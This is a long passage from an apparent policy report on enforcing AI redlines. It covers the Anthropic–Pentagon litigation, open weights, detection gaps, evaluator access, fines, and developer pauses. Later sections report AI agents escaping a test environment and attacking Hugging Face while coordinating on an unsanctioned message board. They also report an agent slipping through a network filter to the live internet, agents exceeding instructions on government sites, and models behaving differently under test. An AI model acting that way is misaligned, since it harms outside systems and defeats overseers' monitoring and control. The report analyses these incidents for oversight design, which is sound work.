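Anthropic gave two kinds of reason for its limits. It thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and it thought existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance. The first is a claim about the product, on which a developer has knowledge that its customer lacks. The second is mostly a claim about what the law should be, where a supplier has no special authority. (Amodei also gave a technical reason concerning surveillance, that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.)

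The Department replied that a company should not hold a veto over military operations. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told officials in December to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to its limits. Thayer (2026), who also filed a brief for the Department, defends it in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a supplier of critical AI creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. This objection is serious because a commander can hardly call a supplier during an attack. It is a good reason to buy from another supplier, and Anthropic offered to help the Department do so.

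The lawsuits concerned what the government did beyond that. On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it due process and exceeded the statute, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". Officials had first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but Anthropic could not see the Department's prompts, or alter or disable a model once the Department had it. The government then cited instead the risk that a future version might arrive "poisoned".

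The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, under the other statute, which is not limited to adversaries. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains the reasoning. The majority read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, so a supplier's actions can make it a risk whatever its motives. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deceptive and subversive acts. She warned that under the majority's reading any contractor becomes a risk if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Department considers unreasonable.

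Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the exclusion under the second statute stands. The California ruling never obliged the Department to keep using Claude. According to MeriTalk, Michael said in June that the Department had completed about two-thirds of its move to other systems.

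OpenAI announced an agreement with the Department within hours of the break and published its account of the terms on 28 February. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but said the agreement protected three limits of its own, on mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The weapons clause rules out independent AI control where law or Department policy requires a human in control, so it relies on the government's rules. Anthropic wanted limits that went further. In early March OpenAI added wording against the intentional surveillance of Americans.

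The two companies' terms differ more in how they are enforced. OpenAI said it would supply its models only through the cloud, run its own safety measures on them and keep security-cleared staff involved. Anthropic's limits on Claude Gov were, in the district court's words, "purely contractual". OpenAI, which accepted the Department's wording, therefore apparently kept more technical control than Anthropic, which the Department accused of wanting a veto. In an internal memo that the press obtained, Anthropic's Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater", though as a competitor he was not a neutral judge.

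A former Google DeepMind researcher has proposed terms that combine the two approaches. *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* would require cloud deployment for any use connected with targeting or profiling individuals, so that the supplier could monitor it and suspend access. A customer could run a model on an isolated network only for other work, and only after the supplier had removed the model's targeting and profiling abilities. If a government insisted on "all lawful use", the supplier would ask for the legal memoranda showing that the intended uses were lawful. An agency would also have to notify the supplier before sharing access with another agency. These terms would make a use ban much easier to enforce, but on Judge Henderson's account of the majority's reasoning, they would also make the supplier easier to exclude.

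### Open weights, modified models, foreign developers and armies

Some developers publish a model's weights, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. The developer then loses control over how the model is used. Its licence may forbid emotion monitoring, but the developer cannot see who is doing it and has no account to suspend. A legal ban on the use is more effective, because the Dublin call centre is still a deployer in the EU and the ban still applies to it. The AI Act's exemption for free and open-source systems does not cover banned practices.

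Conditions on capability can work well until an open model is released, but hardly at all afterwards, because a developer that discovers a dangerous ability a month later can withdraw its own copy but not the thousands already downloaded. A labour redline could still be partly enforced after release. A regulator could forbid companies to deploy an open model without an account of the labour behind it, but private users would go on running their copies.

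Under the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that modifies a model generally becomes a model provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25. If the Lyon company adapts the model to telephone calls with 10^22 operations, it uses 1/3,000 of the original computation and remains only a system provider.

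The threshold spares small companies from documenting a model they did not build. But removing a model's trained refusals takes very little computation, so someone could make a model much more harmful without taking on a model provider's duties. The original developer could fairly say that it had not released the model in that state. The "significant technical modification" test in the EU's new ban on sexual deepfakes divides responsibility at a similar point.

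The AI Act applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. In practice, a developer with no staff, assets or paying customers in the EU has little to fear from a fine, so governments tend to restrict access to its products instead. The Global Network Initiative's *"Hard" Governance in AI Deployment* notes that some countries restrict tools such as DeepSeek's, from China, on government devices, and others block certain AI services entirely. A use ban can still apply to the local employer, but under a labour disclosure rule, regulators have nobody to question if the foreign developer does not reply.

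Armies, by contrast, are exempt because legislators chose to leave them out of the AI Act. No US statute bans either of the uses Anthropic refused to allow, so a supplier's contract may be the only limit beyond general law. Conditions on capability depend less on the customer, because a developer can test a model before knowing who will buy it. But developers sometimes relax safeguards for a trusted customer. On Claude Gov, the monitoring tool recorded risk scores but could not intervene, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

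### Upstream and downstream duties

One argument for placing duties on model developers is that a regulator can supervise a dozen frontier developers far more easily than a million businesses that use their models. Each product also inherits the model's abilities, so one correction by the developer can protect everyone downstream. Some facts are also available only to the developer. A call centre that uses a model cannot test whether it would help someone make a pathogen, or trace who labelled its training data.

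But a developer often can't tell a forbidden use from a permitted one. The California company may receive a recording of two voices with no indication of which belongs to the employee. It could refuse to detect anger in any voice, but that would also stop lawful work with customers. In 2025, for example, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, and the model refused some of its prompts. Caution about disease questions makes much more sense when a stranger is asking than when a public health agency is. According to the court order, Anthropic worked promptly with the government and outside partners after learning of the problem, so that the agency could use the model in a way that suited its mission.

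Relying on a few developers to refuse a use also has drawbacks. If one developer refuses, the customer can turn to a less demanding competitor, and Hegseth told Anthropic that the Department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. If all the developers refused together, a handful of companies would be deciding what an elected government may do. A statute avoids both problems because it binds the customer and every supplier. The proposed framework for government contracts lets the supplier drop its own limits once Congress passes substantial legislation on the same uses.

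It seems best to give each duty to whoever can both discover the problem and stop it. For dangerous capabilities and labour records, that is usually the developer, with joint liability where the developer also controls the work. For emotion monitoring, it is the employer, which knows whose voice the software is analysing and what managers do with the result. The software company should also have a duty, because it can separate the agent's side of the call from the customer's and the employer may not be able to. If all of them have the same duty, each may rely on the others to carry it out. The California developer could accept a promise from the company in Lyon, which accepts one from the company in Dublin, without anyone checking whose voices the software is analysing.

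## How a breach is found

An agent at the Dublin call centre might discover the emotion software when a manager mentions the agent's "mood" in a performance review, and could then complain to a regulator. Nobody there could discover this way that the underlying model can help make a pathogen, or that the workers who labelled its training data were never paid. Different rules therefore need different methods of detection, and many of the rules governments have written so far don't specify one.

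### Detection in twenty jurisdictions

The best evidence on this point is a survey by Schwab and colleagues, which covers the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions. Four are in Europe (France, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom), six in Asia and the Pacific (Australia, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan), three in Latin America (Brazil, Chile and Peru) and three in sub-Saharan Africa (Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa). The others are Canada, Israel and the United Arab Emirates. The researchers chose the jurisdictions to represent a range of regions and levels of economic and political weight, and partly by which languages they could read.

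Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and the websites of ministries and regulators. They included a document if it defined general-purpose AI (or a subclass such as generative AI), or if its provisions responded to risks specific to general-purpose AI. They excluded defence and national security rules, court rulings and most voluntary industry commitments. They found 101 documents, including statutes, national strategies and unpassed bills, with 382 relevant provisions. They also recorded 205 "confirmed absences", where a completed search found nothing on a topic.

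For each prohibition, the researchers coded its target, its legal form, any means of detecting a breach, and who had to do the monitoring. An AI model proposed the codes for most records, and a researcher checked each one against the original text. Outside experts then reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction.

Of the 127 prohibitions, 90 target a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. The use prohibitions are more often binding, and about half of the use prohibitions specify some means of detection, compared with two-fifths of the capability prohibitions. Only one prohibition concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive cyber capability. No prohibition sets a capability threshold, so a tester who wanted to enforce a prohibition would have to decide what level of ability to look for.

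About 71 of the prohibitions (56%) contain nothing on who would notice a breach. Of the rest, more than half rely on the regulated party to monitor itself, 30% do not make clear who should do the monitoring, and only 14%, or about eight prohibitions, name an outside monitor, such as the police in Taiwan or a returning officer in Singapore.

These figures describe what the documents require, not what officials do. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", even though it is not legally binding. The counts also give more weight to long documents, because the researchers normally made one record per section. They built their categories partly from the EU AI Act, which helps explain why the EU appears to have the most complete rules. The sample is not random, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

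### Why the strictest bans are the least watched

Of the 39 absolute bans, 27 specify no means of detection, compared with about half of the other 88 prohibitions. Schwab and colleagues attribute the difference to the documents that contain absolute bans, mostly criminal statutes and ethics charters. Criminal law relies on victims to complain and police to investigate, while charters rely on the fear of a bad reputation. Neither obliges anyone to keep looking for breaches. Conditional bans usually belong to administrative regimes, such as product safety, that already have a supervisor.

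Placing conditions on a use also creates records. A police force that wants to use live face recognition under one of the EU's exceptions normally has to ask a court or an independent authority for approval, so that body knows about the operation. There is no such record when a company secretly builds a forbidden database of faces, because there is no approval to apply for.

A law can work without specifying how to detect a breach, as long as victims know what happened and can report it. Laws against assault rarely specify a detection method, for example, and people still report assaults. A person may well come across a sexual deepfake of themselves, but may never learn that a secret social score is why their housing application failed. A dangerous capability has no victim until somebody uses it. The lack of detection mechanisms therefore matters most for hidden uses and dangerous capabilities.

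Governments could add a way to check compliance without rewriting the ban. The Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own data protection rules, prohibited some commercial uses of AI in 2023 unless certain conditions were met, and in 2026 it added a system of accredited bodies to certify compliance. Other jurisdictions often have the necessary experts. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but no document in the survey makes any of these bodies responsible for monitoring a prohibition. Only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on an evaluation's findings.

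### Complaints, inspections and whistleblowers

People close to a forbidden use are usually best placed to notice it. An agent at the call centre could complain, or an engineer at the software company could leak the contract. A journalist could compare the experiences of agents at several firms. An inspector could then demand the software's settings and the reports it had sent to managers, which would show whether it was analysing the agents or only the customers.

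Relying on complaints is cheap because the regulator does not have to examine every employer in the country, but it finds some breaches much more easily than others. Agents on temporary contracts may be afraid to complain, and they cannot complain about software they have never heard of. A regulator that investigates only complaints will therefore tend to miss the workplaces where employees have the least power, the ones the ban on emotion recognition is mainly meant to protect. Unannounced inspections and a register of the vendors' customers would help.

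Even a well-founded complaint may not prove a breach. The experts at The Future Society's session thought this was a particular problem for psychological manipulation. Its effects vary between people and often appear late, so it is hard to decide what counts as "material" manipulation and to show that an AI system caused a particular person's distress. Several participants feared that if regulators waited for quantified evidence, they might never address widespread harm that was hard to measure. The session's recommendations included continuous monitoring of systems with many users, automated incident reporting and periodic checks by third parties.

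Incident reports could reveal harm that no single victim would recognise, but existing reporting duties are weak. Schwab and colleagues found 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents. Only three state both a deadline and a consequence for missing it, and ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own. Under each duty, an organisation reports on its own product or activity. If five companies' chatbots each contributed to two similar injuries, each company would see two unusual cases. No authority in the sample is responsible for combining the reports to find all ten.

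Punishing companies for what they report can also discourage reporting. India's AI governance guidelines propose a national incident database in which reporting would carry no threat of a penalty. That should produce more information, but a regulator also needs some way to deal with a company that repeatedly reports the same breach. One solution would be to protect prompt reports of a first incident and punish concealment.

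### Tests before release

Waiting for complaints about a dangerous capability could mean waiting for an attack, so someone has to test the model first. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluating AI or verifying claims about it. Ninety involve self-assessment and thirty provide for an independent third party, with some overlap. Only six are binding, and only two of those impose tests on the model's developer, one in the EU and one in South Korea. Most of the provisions that name a test do not define a failing result. Tests of "human uplift", which measure how much a model adds to what people could already do, appear only twice, although the threshold for biological weapons worked out earlier depends on that quantity.

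Developers are in some ways well placed to test their own models because they have the weights, training records and specialist staff, but they also choose the questions and interpret the answers. In May 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Part of the argument relied on a survey about the use of Anthropic's models, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

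Even good data may leave it uncertain whether a threshold has been crossed. Anthropic's threshold for automated research refers to progress at twice the previous rate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that the capability scores of Anthropic's models had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and other analyses of the data gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9. The threshold of 2 lies well inside both ranges. METR also had to estimate how much of the acceleration was due to AI, and guessed about 80%.

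METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, covers the company's August report. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The measurements could not settle the question, and the company based its judgement on what it expected of future models rather than on what it had observed.

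Tests can also reveal behaviour nobody was looking for. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two frontier developers reported that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems and people during capability tests. The Institute recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs.

Finding no bad behaviour is much less informative than finding some. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that plans to audit companies are more advanced than the science they depend on. Companies do not yet make structured claims, of a kind an outsider could confirm or refute, about the risk of losing control of AI. They publish scores on tests of alignment (how well a model's aims match those its developers intended), but training may have taught the models to do well on those tests without improving their alignment. Models may also behave differently in tests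 than in ordinary use.

Regulators could begin with claims that are easier to check. Participants in The Future Society's session suggested that regulators measure whether developers follow their own published safety policies. An auditor can establish whether a company ran a promised test before release, even if nobody agrees on how much the test proves. Participants also proposed that computing providers log large AI workloads and disclose the logs, which would help regulators find models that nobody had submitted for testing.

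### A test applied to 1,000 models

Even a fairly accurate test can produce mostly false alarms if breaches are rare. Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 models, of which ten are in breach of a capability limit. The test catches 90% of the models in breach and wrongly flags 5% of the others. (These figures are invented.)

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In breach | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Not in breach | about 50 | about 940 | 990 |

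Only nine of the roughly 59 flagged models, about 15%, are in breach. False alarms outnumber true ones because there are 99 times as many compliant models as models in breach.

A law that automatically withheld every flagged model would stop nine dangerous releases and about 50 harmless ones, or 5.5 false alarms for every true one. It would still do more good than harm if releasing a model in breach were more than 5.5 times as bad as withholding a harmless one. Delaying a release by a few weeks to prevent help with a pathogen easily meets that condition. Permanently withdrawing a model that hospitals already rely on, because of a much less serious capability, might not.

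This suggests making the automatic consequence of a first alarm temporary and reserving anything permanent for a confirmed breach. A second test with the same error rates but independent errors would flag about eight of the nine models in breach and two or three of the 50 harmless ones, so about 77% of the models flagged twice would be in breach. However, requiring both tests to flag a model would miss two dangerous models instead of one. The two tests' errors may also be related. If the first test flagged a model for repeating harmless textbook biology, a similar set of questions would probably flag it again. The regulator would learn more from a different kind of test, such as a trial with novices in a laboratory.

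The results also depend on which models the regulator tests. Suppose it tested only the 20 most capable models and ten of them were in breach. It would then expect nine true alarms and less than one false alarm, so an automatic rule would rarely punish a harmless model. But a pass would be less reassuring, because about one in ten cleared models would be in breach, compared with about one in 940 in the group of 1,000. Using training computation to select models for testing therefore makes alarms more trustworthy, but not passes.

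### What outside evaluators get to see

Better access for evaluators can reduce both kinds of error, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They distinguish three depths of access:

- **Black-box access** lets evaluators send prompts to the model and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning.
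- **Grey-box access** adds limited information about the model's internal state, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. Evaluators may also train the model further on their own data.
- **White-box access** lets them examine and alter the model's internal workings in full.

The extra access matters because a model may refuse a question that it could answer. An evaluator with black-box access can try many prompts but cannot cover everything a user might ask. Further training can bring out an ability that the model has learned not to show. Word probabilities let evaluators estimate how often a model would give a dangerous answer without collecting thousands of samples.

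What evaluators find also depends on how much time they have. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 had a week or less. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that black-box access lasting only days was still common. They think evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only the obvious problems, because that is too little time to design new tests or rerun failed ones.

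METR has since obtained much more than that in some cases:

| When in 2026 | Companies | Access |
|---|---|---|
| February to March | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Each company's most capable internal models, with their raw reasoning, and non-public information on how staff used and monitored AI |
| Summer | OpenAI | Two planned days on the premises to investigate an incident, then two return visits because the first data were inadequate |
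| 12 August to 29 October | Anthropic | Eleven weeks for the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff, with about fifteen staff interviews and internal data |
| From October | Anthropic | "Employee-like access" for a team of six |

The eleven-week assessment took about 27 person-weeks of work and covered one question at one company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and says the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, cautions that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

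Evaluators may be unable to publish much of the evidence they see. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know that the evidence exists but cannot judge it themselves.

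The four-company exercise in the spring had weaker safeguards, which METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes openly. Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could have left the exercise without the public knowing. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also relies on good relations with the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, though, the companies had no right to approve the final report.

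Companies have legitimate reasons for caution. An evaluator who works with several developers could carry one company's methods to another, and details of how to defeat a safeguard would help attackers. Supervising visitors also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these problems with measures that other industries already use, such as secure reading rooms, temporary accounts and non-disclosure agreements. During a longer evaluation, the developer may also keep changing the model, so that the version tested differs from the one released.

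All these arrangements depend on the developer's consent. Schwab and colleagues report that nothing in their sample requires outside evaluations of this kind. Signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month. Relying on consent is a serious weakness for a breach-triggered redline, because a developer that expects to fail has the most reason to refuse.

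### Disclosures and supplier audits

The labour redline partly avoids this problem by treating a missing disclosure as a breach. A regulator can tell without laboratory testing that a developer has filed nothing, though detecting a false filing is much harder.

A regulator can often check a company's water and electricity figures against an outside record, such as the utility's meter readings. Governments have done little to require such figures for AI specifically. Schwab and colleagues found no AI-specific environmental obligation in force in any of the twenty jurisdictions they examined, although general environmental law may still apply. Fewer independent records exist for working conditions, so companies usually rely on auditors who visit suppliers, examine their books and interview workers.

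Such audits can fail badly. In August 2012 Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi, received a certificate under SA8000, a private labour standard. About three weeks later a fire there killed more than 250 people. One disaster does not show how often audits miss abuses. To find that out, researchers would need to compare audit results with another source, such as confidential interviews held away from the workplace, because the results leave out whatever the auditors failed to find.

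Sampling is one reason to expect audits to miss many breaches. Suppose a labelling firm has withheld wages from ten of its 200 workers, and an auditor interviews 20 workers chosen at random. There is about a 34% chance that the auditor interviews none of the ten. If each affected worker has only a 50% chance of speaking openly when interviewed, the chance of missing the abuse rises to about 60%. It would be higher if the firm chose the interviewees, or if the abuse took place at a subcontractor the auditor did not know about.

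Data work is easier to audit than garment work in one respect, because labelling platforms often pay people electronically for each task. An auditor could check every payment instead of interviewing a sample of workers, and so detect withheld wages quite reliably. Payment records would be less useful for calculating hourly pay, because workers also spend unpaid time looking for tasks and redoing rejected ones. The records would not show whether workers were threatened or exposed to distressing material.

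The base-rate problem changes if breaches are common. Suppose 400 out of 1,000 suppliers are in breach, and an audit catches half of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others. The audit flags 230 suppliers, of which 200 (87%) are in breach. But it also clears 200 suppliers that are in breach, 26% of those that pass. At these rates, a regulator could reasonably suspend a supplier that failed, but refuse to accept a pass as proof that a developer had met the condition.

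## What follows a breach

If an authority catches the Dublin call centre analysing its agents' voices, it can fine the company and order it to stop. A fine does much less about a dangerous model that thousands of people have already downloaded. The main consequences differ in when they take effect and who pays for them:

| Consequence | When it takes effect | Who bears the cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
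| Fine | After a breach and an investigation | The offender | A rich firm may treat it as a price |
| Damages | After harm, usually through a lawsuit | The offender, who pays the victims | Victims must know about the harm and prove its cause |
| Withdrawal from the market | After release | The supplier and its lawful customers | It cannot reach downloaded copies |
| Refusal of release | Before release | The developer, and users who have to wait | It does not stop the developer using the model internally |
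| Halt to training | During development | The developer | Outsiders can rarely check that work has stopped |

Only damages compensate the person harmed. The EU has withdrawn its proposed AI liability directive, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes, so victims must rely on EU rules for defective products and on other existing law. The product rules mainly cover losses such as injury and damaged property. A worker who missed a promotion because software mistook a tired voice for an angry one would need a different claim, perhaps under employment or data protection law.

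A company can end a withdrawal, refusal or halt by supplying whatever was missing, so it has a reason to fix the problem quickly. A company that is fined can pay and leave a poor safeguard as it was, unless the authority also orders a change.

### How large a fine has to be

A fine deters a firm that cares only about money if the fine multiplied by the chance of detection is at least as large as the firm's gain from the breach. If a firm would gain €10 million from a banned use and an authority has a one-in-ten chance of catching it, the fine must be at least €10 million ÷ 0.1, or €100 million.

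The AI Act caps fines for breaches of Article 5 at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 7% figure exceeds €35 million once turnover passes €500 million, but it reaches €100 million only when turnover is about €1.43 billion (100 ÷ 0.07). A firm with a turnover of €500 million or less faces a fine of at most €35 million, which would deter it only if the chance of detection were above about 29%.

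Small and medium-sized firms face the *lower* of the two figures. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million could pay at most €700,000. If the chance of detection is one in ten, that fine deters only breaches that would earn the company less than €70,000. The lower ceiling keeps a single mistake from bankrupting a small company, but an app that undresses people in photographs may do its victims just as much harm when a small company makes it.

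Above €500 million in turnover, the largest fine deters any gain below 0.7% of turnover (7% × 10%). This estimate is generous because authorities must keep fines proportionate and will often stay well below the maximum. If they typically imposed a quarter of the maximum, the turnover needed for a €100 million fine would rise to about €5.7 billion.

The calculation also leaves out lost customers, bad publicity and orders to stop, all of which add to deterrence. Confiscating the gain would lower the necessary fine only from €100 million to €90 million, because nine times out of ten the firm keeps the money undetected. Raising the chance of detection to 20% would halve the necessary fine to €50 million, so a government might do better to pay for more inspections than to raise the maximum fine.

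Refusing release changes the developer's calculation much more. If every developer must submit its model and the regulator reliably notices missing safeguards, p is close to 1, and a delay that costs slightly more than the safeguards would be enough to deter a breach. Withdrawal still depends on somebody finding the breach, but its cost grows with the value of the product. If a model that earns €20 million a week is withdrawn for five weeks, the developer loses €100 million, and a hospital that uses the model lawfully also has to go without it.

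### The enforcement record of Article 5

Authorities have been able to enforce the bans in Article 5 since 2 August 2025, six months after they took effect. In early 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum reported that nobody had announced any enforcement. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described a case about model developers' duties as the first test, so there had apparently been no prominent Article 5 case by then. The bans on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material did not apply until 2 December 2026.

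The record may be empty because firms are complying, because nobody is finding breaches, or because authorities are still organising themselves. The last is certainly part of the reason. Member states had until August 2025 to name their authorities, and many are dividing the work among several. Under the Irish bill of February 2026, the Workplace Relations Commission would enforce the ban on emotion recognition at work, while the Central Bank would handle banned practices in the financial services it regulates. An agent in Dublin would therefore complain to a body that knows about workplaces but may see too few AI cases to develop much technical skill.

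Data protection law already covers some of the same practices. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints, roughly €650,000, for using software that analysed emotions in recorded customer calls. If the chance of detection is one in ten, a fine of that size deters violations that would gain a company up to about €65,000.

### Grok's sexualised images

Around the start of 2026, users of X were getting Grok, the platform's built-in chatbot, to undress women and children in photographs. Article 5 did not yet cover such images, so European regulators turned to other laws. According to The Future Society, Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act in January, and the European Commission opened one under the Digital Services Act the same month. Ireland's Data Protection Commission followed in February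 under the General Data Protection Regulation.

The maximum fines under the two platform laws, 10% of worldwide revenue in the UK and 6% of turnover in the EU, are comparable to the AI Act's. But the choice of law affects what investigators look for. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, so the Commission must determine whether X did this before adding Grok's features. A small website that only digitally undresses people in photos would not have the same duty. The new Article 5 ban also covers that website, and it applies when somebody supplies the tool, before any picture spreads.

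Indonesia and Malaysia acted faster, blocking Grok in January and restoring access within weeks, after X promised better safeguards. In effect, they treated missing safeguards as grounds for withdrawal and accepted a promise to add them as enough to end it. But officials chose this response after the images had appeared, and no rule had specified in advance which safeguards X needed to keep Grok online. The blocks also cut off everyone who used Grok for harmless purposes.

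### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their test environment and spent several days attacking Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI used the main model involved only for internal research. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the agents were trying to complete cybersecurity tests. OpenAI also found evidence that its training might have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour.

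OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and halted the tests. It connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed the attack on 21 July, according to *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*. A rule that applied only to release could not have prevented the damage, because the agents caused it during testing.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that after the breach, the company stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed the work piece by piece to decide what could resume. OpenAI cites no existing rule that required the pause, so it looks like a decision managers made in an emergency.

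On 7 August OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. At that level, OpenAI is supposed to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. The company said it had wanted time to meet its standards, citing both the break-in and Astra, but did not present these steps as the halt its framework required. Some training and evaluation of Astra continued in environments that met the new security requirements.

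The framework led to part of the response. Because Astra might be Critical, OpenAI applied its strictest security to work on the model and began monitoring every use of it with tools. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI also slowed Astra's release. But managers decided to pause the wider training and chose how long the pause would last.

By 1 September OpenAI had run more tests and concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* sets out stronger safeguards for releasing it. The framework allows a release because the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI judges whether they are adequate. A group of senior staff makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can reject, subject to oversight by a board committee. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness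 Framework* had criticized OpenAI in 2025 for not yet having worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities.

Anthropic reached a different conclusion that August, saying it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its report. Its models had also gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests, after staff accidentally gave them internet access. Both companies may have been right, because the incidents differed in scale and cause, but each assessed its own incident.

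### The September pause

On 20 September an OpenAI agent reached the live internet during a training run that was supposed to use a stored copy of the web. The agent found a gap in the filter that controls which internet addresses a program can look up, and used it to reach a public chatbot. According to OpenAI's explanation, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The incident exposed a gap in the network restrictions, so OpenAI stopped the run. It later decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

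Stopping the affected run is close to a breach-triggered redline in practice, because OpenAI had written down a condition and the work that depended on it ended when the condition turned out to be false. The wider pause, which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates from 20 September to 1 October, was again a management decision.

OpenAI's conditions for resuming training were to confirm that it had closed the gap and to do more adversarial testing. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes a looser condition, that OpenAI would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". None of these conditions required an outside body to agree. OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal government websites over the summer,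 so public pressure may have influenced the decision.

The company has since formalized more of its response. Under its August procedure, the monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The system relies partly on the model's written reasoning, which is not always an accurate guide to a model's goals, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

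Half an hour is a long time to deliberate when hundreds of agents are working at machine speed. The rules OpenAI published on 18 November remove that delay for one kind of breach. Work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Staff can also order a research job to stop, which ends the model's output within 35 seconds.

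An automatic rule works well here because a connection to the internet is a definite event that a machine can log, and a false alarm leaves some computers idle. Most of the conditions in a safety case are harder to check. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because new abilities appear at each level and make safety arguments less rigorous than those in aviation or nuclear power.

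### California's lawsuit and the European Commission's inquiries

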